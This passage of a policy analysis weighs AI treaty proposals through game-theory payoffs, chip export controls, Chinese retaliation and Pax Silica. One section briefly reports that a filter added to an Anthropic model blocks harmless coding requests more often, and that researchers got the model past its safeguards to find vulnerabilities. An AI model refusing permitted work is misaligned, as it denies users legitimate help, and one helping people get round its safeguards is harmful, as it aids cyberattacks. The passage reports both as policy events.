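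These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but the middle-power drafters expect a prize of this kind. Their earlier work, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, extending its lead until it has a decisive strategic advantage, the power to prevail over everyone else. A government could find this prize tempting without being sure of winning it. A one in ten chance at a prize worth 130 units is worth 13, more than all the trade in the example.

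The table leaves out an important part of MIRI's case, the view that a single project could endanger everyone, including the country that runs it. In the table, the lone outsider gets 16 units of safety from the other countries' restraint even though it keeps racing. If one racer destroyed the safety benefit for all, the lone outsider would get 17 instead of 33 and would do better to join and get 32.

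A government that believed this would again be in a tipping game, but one where joining is better only if all four other countries join. If only three did, joining would bring 9 units and staying out 20. Every country would therefore have to trust all the others, as in the Low version. That helps to explain why MIRI's draft devotes so much space to inspections and allows the United States and China each to run its own intelligence effort to check on the other.

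The two proposals therefore differ mainly in whose beliefs have to change first. MIRI's plan requires the leaders of both superpowers to accept that racing is dangerous even for the winner. The middle-power plan requires only its founders to accept this at the start, and they would then try to coerce the rest. In this model, coercion works only while the trade a country would lose is worth more than its expected gain from racing.

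The drafters acknowledge this limit. They warn that a superpower that thinks superintelligence is within reach may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and that even complete economic isolation may fail. In the formula, *g* rises as superintelligence seems nearer, while *T* shrinks as the superpowers learn to make their own chips. Both changes raise the tipping point, so an agreement that could have tipped early might be unable to a few years later.

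One critic suggested that a government expecting superintelligence in two to five years would accept enormous losses. One of the drafters thought the point reasonable, but replied that harsh economic measures could still slow a superpower's programme and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. That is a much weaker claim than saying sanctions would persuade a superpower to join. The military deterrent is also doubtful. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but it's hard to say which AI project would justify using them, and a nuclear threat can't be carried out in small steps. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* itself lists a pre-emptive attack on the leader's AI programme as a route to a major war.

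### Pressing members one at a time

The drafters want members to impose penalties together, partly so that any retaliation falls on all of them. The same critic objected that the United States could instead make offers or threats to each member separately, which would give early members good reason to leave.

Outsiders could not threaten members in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, but the payoffs show why threatening just one member might be enough to break up a coalition. Suppose four of the five players in the High version have joined. Each gets 17 tokens and would get 14 by leaving, so all of them stay. An outsider that can credibly threaten one member with a loss of more than 3 tokens if it stays will drive it out. The remaining three then get 12 tokens each and would get 15 by leaving, so they have a reason to leave too, although nobody has threatened them.

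Washington could apply such pressure through licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and its security relationships, according to Brookings. Brookings expects that even a modest effort by middle powers to build shared AI capacity might provoke some of these measures. An agreement designed to stop American companies from developing more advanced AI would give Washington a much stronger reason to act. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A government with such a project would have a lot to lose by joining the agreement.

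Many of the likely founders, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, have already signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter which said that countries couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organization, but the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power treaty. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

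The United States can also offer rewards. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up aiming for full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and heavy investment in infrastructure. A country with something the United States wants can get a better deal on its own than as one signatory among many. The countries that control chip-making inputs are in that position. Their leverage makes them valuable to the coalition, but it also gives the United States a reason to buy them off.

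A series of summits on military AI, started by middle powers, provides a little evidence on whether such states act together without a superpower. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that more than 50 states endorsed the first declaration, which the United States and China both supported. More than 60 endorsed the second, which only the United States supported, and 40 had endorsed the third and latest, which neither supported. The fall may have other causes, and RSIS doesn't conclude that the summits have lost their relevance. These were only declarations, however, whereas members of the middle-power agreement would have to give up trade and accept retaliation.

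The drafter who answered the critic admitted that the first version hadn't dealt with pressure on individual members, and suggested very heavy penalties for any country that defects. In the example above, a penalty of 4 tokens for leaving would keep the three remaining members in. Such a penalty would also make governments more careful about signing, particularly at 20 per cent, when they couldn't know whether enough others would follow.

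The drafter thought conviction mattered more. A government that joined mainly for economic or diplomatic reasons would be easy to tempt away. It would be much harder to tempt a government that expected even the best outcome of the race to leave it at the mercy of a single superpower. Brookings suggests more practical protection, such as stockpiles of chips, a wider range of suppliers and software that can move between cloud providers. These would reduce the harm from American retaliation, but they would take years to build, and the drafters think the agreement has to come early to work. Brookings also advises middle powers against using their place in the chip supply chain to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they should be trying to avoid.

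## How countries have responded to restrictions on chips and AI services

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 it briefly cut off foreigners from two American AI models. China has responded with export controls of its own. These events provide some evidence on how outsiders retaliate and what a trade barrier costs each side, which Barrett and Dannenberg had to assume in their payoff tables. They are poor evidence about tipping, because the United States restricts chips mainly to keep its lead over China, and China can't escape the restrictions by joining a treaty.

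### American controls on chips for China

Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 to stay within the American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales to China by requiring a licence, but it reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said at the time that the reversal was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

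The government then allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) gives the terms. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the newest rule.

| Date | American policy |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced chips to China |
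| April 2025 | They need one for the H20 as well |
| July 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States |
| January 2026 | The government starts to judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | Exporters need a licence for chips that data centres anywhere will rent to Chinese companies on a large scale |

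The January policy's conditions included a cap on sales, third-party testing and a ban on military use. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) cites American analysts who thought the sales could still help China catch up, partly because the United States would have trouble checking where the chips went. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, although it had American approval.

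The payoff tables in the linked game included the trade barriers in every round. The United States, by contrast, has tightened and loosened its chip restrictions as the government's priorities changed, and the 25 per cent share gave the government a direct financial interest in loosening them. An outsider that expects a penalty to disappear within months has less reason to join a treaty. A treaty that required its members to withhold chips would be harder to reverse than a national policy, but the members' chip companies would have the same reason to lobby against it.

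### How China retaliated

China has restricted exports of metals to put pressure on the United States, because it can't do so by withholding advanced AI chips. Chip makers need gallium and germanium, and makers of high-performance magnets need rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

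Some of these controls are in force and others are on hold. The dates below come from Global Rift; *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne; and *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

| What China restricted | When | What the United States had just done | Position in early December 2026 |
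| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers | December 2024 | Tightened its chip controls | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
| Seven rare earths | April 2025 | Announced tariffs on most of the world | In force, with a licence for each case |
| Five more rare earths, some battery materials, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

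The April controls came a few days before the H20 restriction, so they were a response to the tariffs. The other two came soon after American export controls. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for the same period. In November 2026 China extended its suspension by only two months.

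China also turned against the American chips it could still buy. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and that November Reuters reported that the government had banned foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. Beijing evidently wanted Chinese chip makers to have that business. In the linked game, losing trade with members is purely a loss to the outsider, but a government that already wants to replace its imports may see some of that loss as an investment in domestic industry.

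### How well the experiment's assumption fits

Barrett and Dannenberg assume that outsiders always retaliate, while Nordhaus assumes that they never do. China's behaviour is much closer to Barrett and Dannenberg's assumption. But China is larger than almost any other outsider would be, and smaller countries might not dare to retaliate.

In the experiment, a trade barrier costs both sides the same amount. China restricted goods that its opponent would struggle to replace, so its retaliation didn't have to do the same amount of harm as the original restriction. Retaliation that costs members more than outsiders would raise the tipping point further.

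China also aimed its metals ban at the United States and left other countries free to buy. An outsider that retaliated against an AI treaty in this way would mostly hurt the member leading it. China's October 2025 controls were much broader and could have affected manufacturers in countries outside the dispute. Those countries might have pressed the United States to settle, or they might have turned against China.

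Students in the linked game could only contribute or accept the trade barriers, with no way to bargain. China found a third option, which was to restrict rare earth exports so that the United States might lower its barriers. Lutnick's account of the H20 reversal suggests that this worked at least once, although the two governments were also negotiating over tariffs and other issues, so it's hard to say how much the rare earths contributed. If a powerful outsider can get a penalty lifted this way, it may never need to join the treaty, even when membership is above the tipping point.

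### Smuggling, renting and replacing chips

A ban on chip sales hurts an outsider only to the extent that the outsider can't get computing power some other way. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China during 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

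A more recent commercial estimate is higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis has found more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. This is a total, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate for 2024 alone.

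For comparison, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading producer, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. So smuggling may have supplied China with about as many chips in a year as its main domestic producer. But smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, so they only partly replace what buyers lost to the restrictions.

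Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control office, said its November rule prevents companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

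A developer with 760 H100s could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about two weeks, whereas the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored would take two years. The American rule counts linked data centres together, but a Chinese company could presumably rent smaller amounts from several unlinked ones, which would be awkward for training a single large model but quite practical for running one.

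It's too early to know how well the rule works. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them abroad, and that the firm has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Part of that loss falls on cloud companies outside China.

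Restrictions should be easier to enforce if suppliers know who their customers are. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) describes Nvidia's plan to make smaller cloud companies verify who is using its chips and where. A treaty like MIRI's, which would let outsiders rent monitored chips, would need much the same verification.

Over time, the outsider can build its own industry. Fudan University argues that a complete cut-off may speed this up, while a supplier that rations its chips can keep the buyer dependent and slightly behind. A total ban imposes the largest penalty at first, but if Fudan is right, that penalty may also shrink fastest. AI models are easier to replace than chips, at least for ordinary uses. Brookings points out that anyone can get near-best Chinese open models at very little cost.

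The laboratory payoffs show how much evasion could matter. If outsiders in the High version recovered half of the trade that members deny them, while members still lost all of their trade with outsiders, the tipping point would rise from 2.5 to 3.3. A player would then gain from joining only after all four others had joined. In the Low version, a player would never earn more by joining.

### The order to cut off foreign users

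In June 2026, a government order made Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is a rare case of a government restricting an AI service rather than a chip. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

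Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, before Anthropic could check users' nationalities, so all users, including Americans, lost access.

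On 26 June the US government let a group of American organizations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Outsiders may have lost little that mattered for security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names eight other models that could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and its argument covers only the abilities in Amazon's report. The company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a longer ban on that model would have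 been harder to get round.

The harm to the United States is easier to see. American customers lost access to both models for more than two weeks, although some organizations got Mythos 5 back early. Anthropic also trained a new filter to satisfy the government, and admits that it blocks harmless coding requests more often. The effect on investors seems to have been modest. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent before the order to 78 per cent after it, but its central estimate of the date hardly changed.

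Fortune (2026) raised the possibility of slower damage if American companies hesitated to release new models and foreign customers turned to suppliers in their own countries. Neither could happen on a large scale in 18 days. But the order gave even close allies a reason to look for alternatives, and Brookings cites it in arguing that middle powers should reduce their dependence on American AI.

In the terms of the linked game, this barrier harmed the country imposing it at least as much as it harmed outsiders. Much of that harm came from haste. If a treaty gave companies several months to set up identity or location checks, they could keep serving customers in member countries, though they would still lose the revenue from everyone else.

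The restriction ended after Anthropic improved its safeguards and worked through the report with American officials. No foreign government could have ended it by changing its own AI policy.

### Pax Silica and what its members get

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, looks more like something a country can join. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including the European Union, which joined in June after France dropped its initial opposition. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

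The *Pax Silica Declaration* is not binding. Its signatories affirm, encourage and seek various forms of cooperation, but the text contains no specific duty, deadline or procedure for settling disputes, and no penalty for outsiders. On AI technology, signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", which is the closest the text comes to a membership benefit. It also mentions "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair economic policies, but nothing closer to a trade barrier.

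Members of Pax Silica could make it stronger. Some observers already call it a "club" whose members could control bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive AI technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

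The declaration's growth from seven signatories to about 25 in eight months can't show whether a penalty brings in members, even though it may look like tipping. Countries give up very little by signing, and they face no penalty under the declaration if they don't. Governments could sign simply because they hope for better access to American technology. Kazakhstan signed and also joined China's rival organization, which would make no sense if either had imposed serious penalties on outsiders. The draft American letter objecting to such double memberships suggests that Washington may want to make them harder.

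So far, joining Pax Silica hasn't protected members from American controls. Singapore was a founding signatory, and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories of that declaration, including Singapore. The same week, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because it feared the chips would end up in China. Morrison Foerster mentions an exemption for buyers with headquarters in the United States, but none for countries that have signed Pax Silica.

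In November 2025, a month before Pax Silica began, the United States approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirates had agreed to remove Huawei equipment and invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University. An American draft rule would have required similar investment for the largest chip purchases worldwide, but the government withdrew it in March 2026. A country can therefore sometimes negotiate an exception to the chip controls by investing in the United States and distancing itself from China. Under MIRI's treaty, it would instead have to accept strict limits on its own AI development.
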